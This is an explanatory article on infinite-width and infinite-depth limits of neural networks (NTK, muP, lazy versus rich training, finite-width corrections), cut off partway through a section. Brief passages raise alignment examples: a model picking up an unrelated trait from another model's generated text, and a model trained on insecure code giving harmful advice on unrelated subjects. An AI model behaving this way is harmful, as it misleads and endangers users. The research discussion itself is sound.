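# Infinite-width and infinite-depth limits as tools for predicting the behavior of large neural networks

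## What are infinite-width and infinite-depth limits, and what could they predict?

An infinite-width or infinite-depth limit is a mathematical idealization of a neural network in which the width or depth grows without bound. Theorists fix a rule for how the training settings change with size, then work out how the network behaves in the limit. An infinite network often obeys much simpler equations than a finite one. Researchers use those equations to choose training settings for large models, to explain what networks learn and in what order, and more recently to study AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

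### Networks, layers and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It receives an input, such as an image or a piece of text, as a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. (A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero.) The neurons' outputs are the layer's activations. The width of a layer, n, is its number of neurons, and the depth of the network, L, is its number of layers.

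Transformers, the networks behind current language models, keep a list of numbers for each word or word fragment in the text. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it, number by number. The list is called the residual stream, and a transformer's "width" is the length of that list.

Training begins with random initialization: a computer draws every weight at random, usually from a bell curve centered on zero. A loss function then scores how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. A gradient step moves every weight a little the other way:

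new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where η is the learning rate. Training repeats this step many times. Nothing in the procedure is secret. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that anyone with access to a network can record every weight, activation and gradient. The obstacle, in their view, is complexity, since a modern system has hundreds of billions of weights whose effects depend on one another.

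### Why a sum over many neurons becomes predictable

Physicists face the same obstacle with a gas, which has too many molecules to track individually. The ideal gas law instead relates pressure, volume and temperature in one equation. Its derivation assumes infinitely many particles, but it describes a real bottle of air quite accurately.

The corresponding argument for networks starts with a single neuron deep inside a freshly initialized network, which adds up n products, each containing a random weight. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the sum has a typical size of √n rather than n. If the weights have variance proportional to 1/n, the sum's typical size stays about the same as the width n grows, and by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a bell curve. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) sets out how the argument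 then repeats, with the spread and correlations of the sums in one layer determining those in the next, through to the output.

Individual neurons remain random in this limit, but averages over a layer's neurons become deterministic. The random error in such an average shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the width, so it is about 10% of a single neuron's spread at a width of 100 and 1% at a width of 10,000. One such average is the similarity between the activations that two inputs produce. The table of these similarities for all pairs of inputs is the layer's feature kernel, and most of the theory concerns averages like these.

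Training makes the weights depend on one another, because they are all updated using the same data. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) showed that in a very wide network, the entries of each activation vector still behave roughly like independent draws from one distribution throughout training, and that a mechanical procedure gives this distribution for each step.

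### One width, several limits

To define an infinite-width limit, a theorist must choose a parameterization, the rule for how initial weight size, layer multipliers and learning rates change as the network grows. Different parameterizations can lead to different limits, and the choice determines which properties of finite networks remain at infinite size.

In a network with one hidden layer, the output is a sum of n contributions, one per neuron, times a prefactor. If the prefactor is 1/√n, the gradient for each neuron's incoming weights carries the same factor, so one gradient step moves those weights by about 1/√n, which vanishes as n grows. Each move changes the output by about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n. Because the moves all push the output in a useful direction, the n changes add up to an amount that does not depend on width.

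The prefactor can instead be 1/n, with a learning rate n times larger. The gradient for each neuron is of order 1/n, and the larger learning rate cancels that factor. The output again changes by an amount that does not shrink as n grows, but this time each neuron does too. The random initial contributions add up to about √n, which the prefactor reduces to 1/√n. This goes to zero as n grows, so the infinite network starts out as the zero function.

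Scaling by 1/√n gives the neural tangent kernel (NTK) limit, in which a fixed table of similarities between inputs determines the whole course of training. Scaling by 1/n gives the mean-field limit, which the maximal update parameterization (muP) extends to deep networks.

Yang and Hu classified the possible limits by examining every rule in which the multiplier, initial variance and learning rate are powers of n. Some rules make the activations or outputs explode, and others prevent training from changing the network's function. They proved that every remaining rule gives either a limit in which the hidden activations change during training or one in which training follows a fixed kernel, but never both. Their theorem covers plain layered networks trained for a fixed number of steps of stochastic gradient descent, and it requires a nonlinear activation function. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023)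 extends this two-way classification to adaptive optimizers, which practitioners use to train language models.

The choice of scaling rule affects performance even at ordinary network sizes. In *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They started with a network of width 64 and widened it under two scaling rules. Widening made the test loss worse under the NTK rule but better under muP, so the worse loss was due to the scaling rule rather than to width itself.

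Depth also requires scaling. If each of L layers adds an output of fixed size to the residual stream, the stream grows without bound as L increases, so theorists scale down each layer's contribution. With a factor of 1/√L, the sum of random contributions stays finite but doesn't vanish, and the stream changes randomly from layer to layer, as in diffusion. With a factor of 1/L, the random part averages out and the stream changes smoothly with depth. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the 1/√L factor to the need for stable signals at initialization, and cites work in which feature learning persists at infinite depth. Simon and colleagues report that transformers reach qualitatively different solutions under the two factors, and consider it unclear which limit matters more. The width and depth limits can't always be taken independently. In networks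 without a residual stream, for instance, the result depends on the ratio of width to depth as both grow.

These limits can help predict the behavior of real networks only if finite networks resemble infinite ones. Many theorists assume they do, and Simon and colleagues call this assumption the Discretization Hypothesis. It treats a real network as a noisy, coarse approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model approximates continuous air with a grid. On this view, finite size saves money but usually reduces accuracy. The hypothesis has no precise formulation or proof yet. Refuting it would require showing that finite size brings a general benefit that no other method can supply.

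### Feature learning, and the lazy and rich regimes

The two width limits differ in feature learning. Researchers disagree about the term's full meaning, but they agree that a network's hidden activations on a given input must at least change from their initial values. Yang and Hu's definition for infinite width says that a parameterization admits feature learning if, for some training run, step and input, the change in the last hidden layer's activations does not shrink to zero as the width n grows. They also showed that, for the parameterizations they studied, the activations change if and only if the feature kernel does. This rules out the possibility that the activations only rotate together, which would leave all similarities between inputs unchanged.

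Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, supplied the standard picture of the difference. A small fixed network, the teacher, produces target outputs, and a larger network, the student, learns to imitate it. Their own illustration has a student of 20 neurons and varies the size of its initial weights. Simon and colleagues reran it with 200 neurons and a single adjustable number, an output multiplier α:

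student output = (α/n) × sum of the 200 neurons' contributions.

The teacher had three neurons, and the inputs had two dimensions, so each neuron's weights appear as a point on a plane. With α = 0.1, the student's weights grew substantially and clustered around the teacher's directions. With α = 30, they hardly moved, although the loss fell in both cases. Theorists call the first kind of training rich and the second lazy.

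When the multiplier α is large, a tiny change in the weights produces a large change in the output, so the student can fit the targets while its weights barely move. Chizat and colleagues proved a general version of this for smooth models whose output starts at zero. Over a fixed training time, the weights travel a distance of order 1/α, and the output stays within order 1/α of the model's linear approximation. Their proof does not require the model to be wide, or even to be a neural network. Width matters because some parameterizations raise the multiplier as the network grows. If α increases like √n, the formula above becomes the 1/√n rule. There is a continuum between the extremes, and Huang and Deng note that whether a sharp transition exists depends on the model.

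On photographs, networks trained in the rich regime are usually much more accurate than those trained in the lazy regime. Chizat and colleagues trained a widened version of VGG-11, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training, compared with 61.7% in the lazy regime. But rich training can also generalize worse. In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024), Nam, Fonseca and colleagues trained a four-layer network on handwritten digits after writing the correct answer into the first ten pixels of each training image. In the test images, those pixels held random answers. The fully trained, rich network relied on the pixels and generalized poorly. A lazy network, in which only the last layer learned, used the whole image and did better.

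Cases like this add to the dispute over stronger definitions. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, define feature learning as change in the NTK during training and call it at least a necessary condition. Nam and colleagues give a reason to doubt that such change is sufficient. They trained a network with a negligible learning rate and strong weight decay. Its feature kernel's similarity to the initial one fell from 1.0 to 0.20, but its accuracy stayed at 10%, the level of guessing. They prefer to measure how few features the last layer uses, a property of the training dynamics defined without reference to accuracy. By that measure, an image classifier trained on completely shuffled labels was about as rich as one trained on correct labels, though its test accuracy was 9.5% rather than 95.0%. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature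 Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, take the opposite approach and measure how easily the activations for different classes can be separated. They find several distinct stages and strategies within what others simply call rich. The minimal definition therefore tests whether a limit can learn features at all, but it is a poor guide to whether those features are useful or safe.

### Five kinds of prediction

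A claim that a limit "describes" real networks can mean several things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for another. Five kinds of prediction are worth keeping apart:

1. Training settings, such as the learning rate that will work best for a model too expensive to tune directly.
2. Loss, the average error over many inputs, and its course during training.
3. Average internal representations, such as the feature kernel of a given layer.
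4. Outputs on individual inputs, such as the probability that a model gives to one particular next word.
5. Behavior outside the training distribution, on inputs unlike those in the training data.

Atanasov and colleagues illustrate all but the last of these. As they widened networks under muP, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant, the loss curves converged, and the feature kernels agreed across widths. Even the output on a single held-out example converged, though they show only one randomly selected example per task.

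The loss is easier to predict than the outputs on individual inputs, because errors on different inputs can cancel in an average. Two classifiers with identical accuracy may fail on entirely different images. Agreement on held-out examples is also weak evidence of agreement on unfamiliar ones. In the digit experiment, a theory that was accurate for images with correct pixels would not have been enough to predict what happened when the pixels were wrong.

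Alignment questions mostly concern individual outputs and behavior outside the training distribution. For example, if one language model writes training text for another, we may want to predict whether the second will acquire a trait of the first that has no evident connection with the text, such as a fondness for a particular animal. This requires a theory of how a gradient step on one input changes the output on a very different input. Similarly, a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, might begin to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Even a perfect forecast of the loss on the coding examples could fail to predict this.

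If a model produces a dangerous output once in every ten million replies, a test of ten thousand replies will almost certainly miss it, but a service that answers a billion requests should expect about a hundred. Outputs this rare barely affect the average loss. A developer needs to know the far tail of the distribution of outputs, where a theory of typical behavior may be least accurate.

### The learning-mechanics program

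In April 2026, Simon and colleagues gathered this line of research into a program they call learning mechanics, a deliberate reference to physics. Its five strands are infinite limits, solvable toy models, empirical laws such as the steady fall of loss with size, the theory of training settings, and regularities that recur across different networks. They want a theory that starts from the actual training procedure, describes coarse aggregate statistics, and makes numerical predictions that an experiment could refute. They care more about average-case accuracy than worst-case guarantees, and they want to be explicit about where the theory stops working.

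They argue that learning mechanics could play a supporting role in safety. A theory that identified the relevant variables of large models would, in their view, help regulators, because it is hard to govern a technology that nobody can describe clearly. It could also help mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Researchers in that field often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, or that only a few concepts are active on any one input. Learning mechanics might establish when such assumptions hold and how these structures arise during training.

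Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They acknowledge that their own program, learning mechanics, is farthest from psychology, and the alignment examples above are largely questions of psychology in this sense. An average-case theory of coarse statistics can bear on them only where the behavior follows from quantities that the theory tracks. A passed-on trait might qualify if the similarity between two inputs' gradients controls it. A one-in-ten-million reply is harder because predicting it requires accuracy in the tail, where an average-case theory offers the least assurance.

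## Why does the neural tangent kernel limit not learn features, and what does that cost?

In the neural tangent kernel (NTK) limit, training can be solved exactly, but the hidden features stay at their random initial values. Both facts follow from a short calculation about one gradient step.

### From a gradient step to a kernel

Write f(x) for a network's output on input x, and ∇f(x) for the list of its derivatives with respect to every weight. If a step changes the weights by a small amount Δ, the output changes, to first order, by the inner product ∇f(x) · Δ. Take the squared loss ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over N training examples, and let eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ be the error on example i. Gradient descent then sets Δ = −η Σ eᵢ ∇f(xᵢ), and substitution gives

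change in f(x) ≈ −η Σ Θ(x, xᵢ) eᵢ, where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The NTK, Θ, measures how much a training step that corrects the output on x′ also changes the output on x. If the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the parameters are perpendicular, training on one input does not change the output on the other.

A finite network's empirical NTK normally changes as the weights do. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that it stays constant during training in the infinite-width limit. Under the 1/√n rule, the kernel of a fully connected network approaches a fixed, computable function at initialization and stays there for any fixed training time. Their proof sends the layer widths to infinity one after another and assumes a smooth activation function, though they doubted that smoothness was essential and used ReLU in their experiments.

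With a constant kernel and very small steps, the training equation is linear:

df(x)/dt = −Σ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

To solve it, split the training errors into the eigenvectors of Θ(X, X), the N × N table of kernel values between training inputs. The component with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−λt), independently of the others. If the table is invertible, training ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)),

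where f₀ is the initial function, X the training inputs and y their targets. This is kernel regression: the network fits every training example and predicts elsewhere from a weighted sum of similarities to those examples.

The initial function is random, but its distribution is also simple. At infinite width it is a Gaussian process, meaning that its values on any finite set of inputs follow a joint bell curve. Layer by layer, ignoring biases, the covariance S and the kernel Θ obey

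S_next(x, x′) = average of φ(u)φ(v),
Θ_next(x, x′) = S_next(x, x′) + Ṡ_next(x, x′) Θ(x, x′).

Here φ is the activation function, u and v are Gaussian variables with the previous layer's covariance, and Ṡ is the same average with φ replaced by its derivative. The first term in Θ comes from training the last layer and the second from training the layers below. Bayesian inference, which conditions the random initial function on the data instead of running gradient descent, uses S alone. S is also fixed, and *Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2019) concludes that infinite Bayesian networks cannot learn representations either.

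### Why the kernel freezes

A network with one input, x = 1, and n linear neurons is enough to show the mechanism:

f = (1/√n) Σ aᵢwᵢ.

The activation of neuron i is wᵢ, and aᵢ is its outgoing weight. The derivative of f is aᵢ/√n with respect to wᵢ and wᵢ/√n with respect to aᵢ, so the NTK is a single number:

K = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ² + wᵢ²).

For the loss ½(f − y)² with error e = f − y, a gradient step subtracts ηe aᵢ/√n from wᵢ and ηe wᵢ/√n from aᵢ. Multiplying out gives exact updates:

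f′ = f − ηeK + (η²e²/n) f
K′ = K − (4ηe/n) f + (η²e²/n) K.

Every term that the linear theory omits has a factor of 1/n. To see how large these terms are, start from K = 2 and f = 1, with a target of y = 3 and η = 0.1. This value of K is typical when the weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution.

| | n = 10 | n = 1,000 | Infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move of a neuron with aᵢ = 1 | 0.063 | 0.0063 | 0 |
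| Output after 1 step | 1.404 | 1.40004 | 1.4 |
| K after 1 step | 2.088 | 2.00088 | 2 |
| Output after 5 steps | 2.423 | 2.3455 | 2.3446 |
| K after 5 steps | 2.425 | 2.0043 | 2 |
| K when the output reaches 3 | 2.67 | 2.008 | 2 |

The first step changes the output by 0.4 at every width, although it changes each activation only by order 1/√n. These small changes add up because neuron i's activation changes in proportion to aᵢ and the output multiplies that change by aᵢ, so each neuron's contribution is proportional to aᵢ², which is never negative.

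The kernel of the ten-neuron network grows by a third during training, which makes the network learn faster. Jacot and colleagues saw both effects in deeper networks. After 200 steps, the kernel of a four-layer network had visibly grown at width 500 but hardly at width 10,000, and in a separate test on handwritten digits, narrower networks converged faster. The kernel can also freeze without the 1/√n prefactor. Yang and Hu showed that the standard parameterization needs a learning rate that falls like 1/n to remain stable, and that with this learning rate it also has a kernel limit.

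St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, object that a layer can change as a whole even if no single neuron does, and they prove that the inner product between two inputs' activations varies during training. In the small example, if the a's and w's contribute equally to K, the first step raises the sum of the squared activations by 0.44 at any width. But that sum is about 10 in the narrow network and about 1,000 in the wide one, so the relative change still vanishes as width grows. Their experiment on word data does not isolate the NTK limit either. Between widths of 10,000 and 30,000, the total change in the last hidden layer rose from 4.9 to 10.6, but the largest change in a single neuron also rose, from 0.096 to 0.138, whereas the limit predicts a fall.

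### What a fixed kernel predicts correctly

The solution explains why networks learn some things before others. Components of the target with large eigenvalues converge first, and for typical kernels these are the slowly varying ones. Stopping training early therefore keeps the broad pattern and leaves out much of the noise. Simon and colleagues list several successes of this theory. It predicts learning curves, which show how average test error changes with the number of training examples, for any target function once the structure of the inputs is known. It explains networks' preference for simple functions in terms of the kernel and the data. It also reproduces double descent, in which test error rises as a model becomes just large enough to fit its training data, then falls as the model grows further.

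Some of this carries over to ordinary networks. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard relabeled the CIFAR-10 photographs by the sign of one NTK eigenfunction at a time. They created about a thousand tasks this way, in order of decreasing eigenvalue, and trained three kinds of network on them. Both the networks and their linear approximations became less accurate as the eigenvalue decreased. One of the networks, a ResNet18, also took longer to fit the later eigenfunctions, and its weights moved further. The initial kernel's eigenvalues therefore ranked the tasks by difficulty, even where the kernel predicted the networks' accuracy poorly.

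### Where trained networks do better

How a network's accuracy compares with its kernel's depends heavily on architecture. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared kernels with networks of the same architectures, trained on CIFAR-10 at a small learning rate and without regularization. One convolutional design flattened its final image-shaped layer into a list, and the other averaged it over positions (pooling).

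| CIFAR-10 accuracy, % | Finite network | NTK | Bayesian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.82 | 58.05 | 58.61 |
| Convolutional, flattened | 56.68 | 66.64 | 66.69 |
| Convolutional, pooled | 80.26 | 76.97 | 78.0 |

Kernels did better than networks in the first two rows and worse in the third, which has the best classifiers. Averaging the outputs of many fully connected networks closed their gap with the kernels, so much of their deficit was random variation between training runs. The Bayesian kernel (last column) omits the term for training the lower layers, yet it did at least as well as the NTK, so the lower-layer "learning" that survives in the kernel limit added little on this task.

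The finite networks in the table were also trained without standard tricks. Using large learning rates, weight decay and early stopping raised the flattened convolutional network's accuracy from 60.7% to 77.5% in the NTK parameterization, compared with 66.8% for its kernel. Large learning rates and weight decay break the correspondence between networks and kernels.

More data and computing power have narrowed the gap between kernels and finite networks on photographs without closing it. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, spread the calculations over many machines and enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set twentyfold with altered copies of its images. Their best kernel reached 91.2% accuracy, against 96.0% for a corresponding finite network, so it made more than twice as many mistakes. Kernels were more competitive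 on other tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, one reached 44.7% without altered copies, between two modern networks at 43.1% and 45.4%. In predicting the effects of protein mutations, kernels beat the best earlier results on three of six tests.

Accuracy at one dataset size doesn't show how fast a method improves with more data, so Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how test error fell with the number of examples N on the task of telling dogs from horses in synthetic photographs. Error fell roughly as N^(−β), with β = 0.307 for a convolutional network, 0.213 for its infinite-width NTK and 0.185 for its empirical NTK at initialization. At these rates, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network, 26 times for the infinite-width kernel and 42 times for the empirical one.

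All three used the NTK parameterization, so they must agree at infinite width. At 1,024 channels, the network's exponent was still 0.279, far from the kernel's. With 4,000 training examples, widening the network first lowered its error, then raised it toward that of the infinite-width kernel.

Whether a fixed kernel hurts accuracy depends on the labels as well as the architecture. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on labels from the kernel's 400th eigenfunction. The network reached 64.7% test accuracy, whereas its linear approximation at initialization reached 92.8%. During training the network's kernel had shifted toward the training labels, which sped up the fitting but hurt generalization. A linear model that used this shifted kernel scored only 57.8%. On a more natural task, separating five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, the shift greatly improved test accuracy for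 some networks, and the networks' advantage over their linear approximations appeared mostly with larger training sets. Eigenfunction labels favor the kernel by construction, so the first result is weak evidence about ordinary photographs, but it does show that a changing kernel helps only on some tasks.

According to theory, feature learning helps when the target depends on a single unknown direction in the input. Suppose the inputs have 100 coordinates and the target is a cubic function of one linear combination of them. Describing this function takes only 100 numbers for the direction and four for the cubic. But the NTK of a fully connected network treats all directions alike, and its prediction is a weighted sum of N functions, Θ(x, x₁) to Θ(x, x_N), which depend on the training inputs but not on their labels. Because these functions can't adapt to the target's direction, the kernel must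 in effect estimate all 171,700 cubic terms in 100 variables. A network that learns features can turn its first-layer weights toward the right direction and then solve a one-dimensional problem.

Simon and colleagues cite several proofs that networks need fewer samples than kernels on targets of this kind, which depend on one or a few directions of Gaussian inputs. Yang and Hu cite a related result that a network in the mean-field limit, unlike one in the NTK limit, can find low-dimensional linear structure in its inputs, with error guarantees that do not worsen as irrelevant dimensions are added. These proofs about stylized data establish that frozen features can be a severe disadvantage, but not how much of the gap on photographs is due to frozen features.

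### Is the optimizer to blame instead?

In *Infinite Width Models That Work*, Sernau (2024) argues that the lack of feature learning does not explain why kernels perform badly. An infinite layer already contains every possible neuron. If training would have moved neurons toward a useful type, the output layer can produce the same function by giving more weight to neurons of that type and less to the rest. Sernau proves that such reweighting can replace any smooth movement of the population of neurons, provided that every neuron has some chance of appearing at initialization. In Sernau's view, kernels perform badly because they reproduce plain stochastic gradient descent, while practitioners use optimizers such as Adam, which adds momentum and adapts the step size for each weight.

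The theorem covers what an infinite output layer can express, but not what it will learn from limited data. Sernau adds that gradient descent on the output layer can find any available reduction in training loss, but many functions fit the same training data and differ on new inputs. Even the Adam-like kernel in the paper predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, so the cubic problem remains. The reweighting also fails at realistic widths. Imitating a shift of one standard deviation in each of 100 incoming weights requires a mean squared reweighting factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, so a real layer would contain essentially none of the neurons it needed.

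Sernau's experiment supports a narrower claim. In a six-layer transformer trained on web text, Sernau replaced the blocks that process each position separately with one of four versions: ordinary blocks, blocks with a frozen first layer, a standard NTK and the Adam-like NTK. The standard NTK did worse than the frozen blocks, which also cannot learn features in those blocks, so the lack of feature learning there does not fully explain its worse performance. The Adam-like NTK closely tracked the frozen blocks. The argument depends on whether it would catch up with ordinary blocks, which Sernau left to future work to show.

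Vyas and colleagues had already tested part of the optimizer explanation by training the network and its kernels with the same method. The network's exponent was 0.310 without momentum and 0.294 when each step used the whole training set, while the infinite kernel's was 0.213 in both cases. So a better optimizer can improve a kernel, but it did not cause the network's advantage on this task.

### Can a fixed kernel transfer what it has learned?

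Pretraining is useful because a model that has learned one task often needs few examples to learn another. Alignment researchers have argued about whether NTK models can do this at all. Skeptics reason that a neuron that detects cars, for example, would have to exist at initialization, because individual neurons don't change during training. Others reply that useful features may be combinations of many neurons, and that some combinations do change. They add that kernels perform well enough on ordinary tasks that it would be odd if transfer in real networks relied on something kernels lack entirely.

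In the example with n neurons, the combinations of weights that change noticeably are the ones the output already uses. The first step changes (1/√n) Σ aᵢwᵢ, with the a's held at their initial values, by about 0.2 at any width. With unrelated random coefficients in place of the a's, the typical change is 0.2/√n, or about 0.006 at a width of 1,000.

The regression formula goes most of the way to settling the matter. After training on an old task, the network computes some function f_old. Training on new inputs X with new targets y then gives

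f_new(x) = f_old(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f_old(X)).

Training on the old task doesn't change an NTK model's kernel, so it affects learning on the new task only through f_old, the function the model starts from. This helps when the old answers resemble the new ones. But if the new task reverses the old labels, the model starts out wrong everywhere and stays wrong on inputs far from the new examples. A network with learned features could keep them and flip the sign of its last layer. For the same reason, an eye detector would help an NTK model only if eyes counted toward the answer in the same way in both tasks.

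The skeptics also expected kernels to fall further behind on harder tasks, and wanted a test on something like ImageNet, which then required too much compute. A later result by Adlam and colleagues on Tiny ImageNet is some evidence against this expectation, though it measured performance on one task, not transfer. The formula also does not rule out kernel-like behavior in a network, such as a pretrained language model, that has already learned features by other means.

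A more basic doubt is whether this simplification helps alignment work. The kernel equations hold when the width far exceeds the number of training examples, but Vyas and colleagues point out that in almost all real training the number of examples exceeds the width. Many gradient steps also remain useful even after careful initialization. A safety method for real networks must therefore work over long training runs in which the features change, and a method that worked only in the NTK limit would be a hint at best. The hardest parts of alignment might also be much the same if developers found their models by random search over programs, in which case a better theory of gradient descent would not solve them.

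The NTK limit is still useful as a test case for safety methods. In this limit, the features are all present at the start, and training combines them through tiny changes to the weights. A method that relies on structure building up slowly during training, so that a developer can watch a harmful capability take shape and intervene, should at least be checked there.

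## Can finite-width corrections restore feature learning to the kernel theory?

In the ten-neuron example above, the kernel grew by a third during training, although the infinite-width theory holds it constant. Finite-width corrections restore this growth through a series in powers of 1/n. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), based on joint research with Boris Hanin, Roberts and Yaida developed the method for deep networks. They wanted a formula for the trained network that includes feature learning but still has an explicit solution.

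### What the first correction adds

Because the initial weights are random, training can produce many different functions, each with some probability. Roberts and Yaida expand this distribution in the width n:

distribution of trained outputs = D₀ + D₁/n + D₂/n² + …

The first term, D₀, is the kernel theory. They calculate D₁ and drop the rest.

The calculation starts from a Taylor series for how the output responds to changes in the weights. At infinite width, only the output and its first derivatives matter. Second and third derivatives enter at order 1/n, and higher ones only at order 1/n² or smaller. The second derivatives determine the rate at which gradient steps change the NTK, and the third derivatives help determine how that rate changes. Because no higher derivatives enter at order 1/n, the equations can be solved to that order. In the solution, the kernel and the hidden features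 change during training. The trained function also depends on the learning algorithm, as it does in practice but not in the kernel limit.

The network f = (1/√n) Σ aᵢwᵢ shows how well this works. With very small gradient steps, its kernel K obeys an exact rule:

K² = K₀² + (4/n)(f² − f₀²).

If the kernel K starts at 2 and training takes the output from 1 to 3, K ends at √(4 + 32/n) = 2 + 8/n − 16/n² + … . The first correction is 8/n.

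| Width n | Exact final K | Infinite-width theory | With the first correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.683 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.0785 | 2 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 2.00798 | 2 | 2.008 |

Making the network ten times wider cuts the infinite-width theory's error by a factor of about 10 and the corrected theory's error by a factor of about 100. Even at a width of 10, the corrected theory overestimates the kernel's growth by only 17%.

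### Why depth divided by width matters

In a deep network, the corrections build up from layer to layer. A layer's feature kernel is an average over n neurons, so it has a random error with variance of order 1/n. This error carries over to the next layer, which adds its own, so after L layers the variance is of order L/n. This holds only if the initial weights have the right size, a condition that Roberts and Yaida call criticality. Otherwise the signal grows or shrinks exponentially with depth.

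For critical networks with L layers of n neurons, they find that the strength of the signal reaching the last layer has a relative variance of about νL/n, where ν is 2/3 for the tanh activation function and 5 for ReLU. In a ReLU network with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, the relative variance is about 0.05, so the signal strength typically differs from its average by about 22%, depending on the random initial weights.

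Feature learning builds up in the same way. Each layer changes the NTK by order 1/n during training, so the total change is of order L/n. For a given width, a deeper network learns more features but also varies more from seed to seed.

The same ratio, L/n, sets the size of the neglected terms. Hanin (2024) made this part of the theory rigorous for networks at initialization in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*. The argument uses cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution and are all zero after the second for a bell curve. In a random network, Hanin found that the fourth cumulant is of order L/n, the sixth of order (L/n)² and the eighth of order (L/n)³. Each further order of the expansion brings another factor of L/n, so a theory that stops after the first correction has an error of order (L/n)². For trained networks, this estimate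 rests on the book's derivations, which Hanin describes as having a physics level of rigor.

Roberts and Yaida also estimate the best ratio. They calculate how much one half of the output neurons reveals about the other half before training, and find that this first rises with depth and then falls. The peak is at

L/n = 4 / ((20 + 3m)ν),

where m is the number of outputs. With ten outputs, this gives 0.12 for tanh and 0.016 for ReLU. But with 50,000 outputs, roughly the vocabulary of a language model, it gives less than 0.0001 for either. The criterion involves no training and no task, so it is weak evidence about which shapes work best in practice.

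The book does not print its experimental checks, on the grounds that readers can easily verify the formulas themselves. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) have since published a test in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*. They calculated the first corrections for several inputs at once and compared them with averages over at least 100,000 randomly initialized networks. At the fourth layer of a fully connected network, the corrected kernels agreed closely with the averages from a width of about 20 upward, where L/n is 0.2 or less. They also proved that for ReLU and similar activation functions, the average NTK of an input with itself needs no correction at any width, though the NTK between different inputs does. These results concern untrained networks, so they support the expansion but don't test its predictions about feature learning.

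### What GPT-3's ratio shows

GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so its depth-to-width ratio is 1/128, or about 0.008. The square of that ratio is about 0.00006. At face value, the first correction to the kernel theory is about 1%, and the remaining error is negligible. St-Arnaud and colleagues note that small ratios are normal in practice.

This reading takes for granted that a formula for plain fully connected networks carries over to a transformer. Roberts and Yaida show that it already changes when each layer adds its output to a copy of its input, as in a residual stream. If each layer multiplies the copy by c, then ν for ReLU becomes

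ν = (1 − c²)(5 − c²).

With c = 0, this formula gives ν = 5, as before, and νL/n is 0.039 for GPT-3's dimensions. With 1 − c² = 1/96, which corresponds to scaling each layer's contribution by 1/√L, νL/n is 0.0003. Fluctuations can therefore differ more than a hundredfold at the same L/n of 0.008. Transformers typically use c = 1 and rely on normalization to keep the signal stable, a case the formula does not cover.

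It is also unclear which width to use. Each of GPT-3's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, has a width of only 128, which would give a depth-to-width ratio of 96/128, or 0.75.

The expansion keeps the dataset fixed while the width grows, but GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, far more than its width. Hanin lists growing datasets and large learning rates as separate ways to leave the kernel regime, and L/n measures neither. GPT-3's L/n of 0.008 suggests that depth alone need not cause large random fluctuations in a network of this shape, but it does not establish that the kernel changed by only 1% in training.

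### A family of rules between NTK and muP

The ratio L/n measures feature learning only under the NTK parameterization. *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies* (Yaida, 2022) derives a family of parameterizations with one adjustable number, s, running from NTK at s = 0 to muP at s = 1. Compared with NTK, each one divides the last layer's initial variance and relative learning rate by nˢ and multiplies the whole network's learning rate by nˢ.

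Yaida requires that signals keep the same order of magnitude in every hidden layer and that all layers contribute equally to the NTK. The first requirement does not apply to the output layer, so s remains a free parameter. The initial outputs would grow with width if s were below 0, and the changes in the NTK would grow with width if s were above 1.

Under these rules, the amount of feature learning is governed by

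γ = L/n^(1−s).

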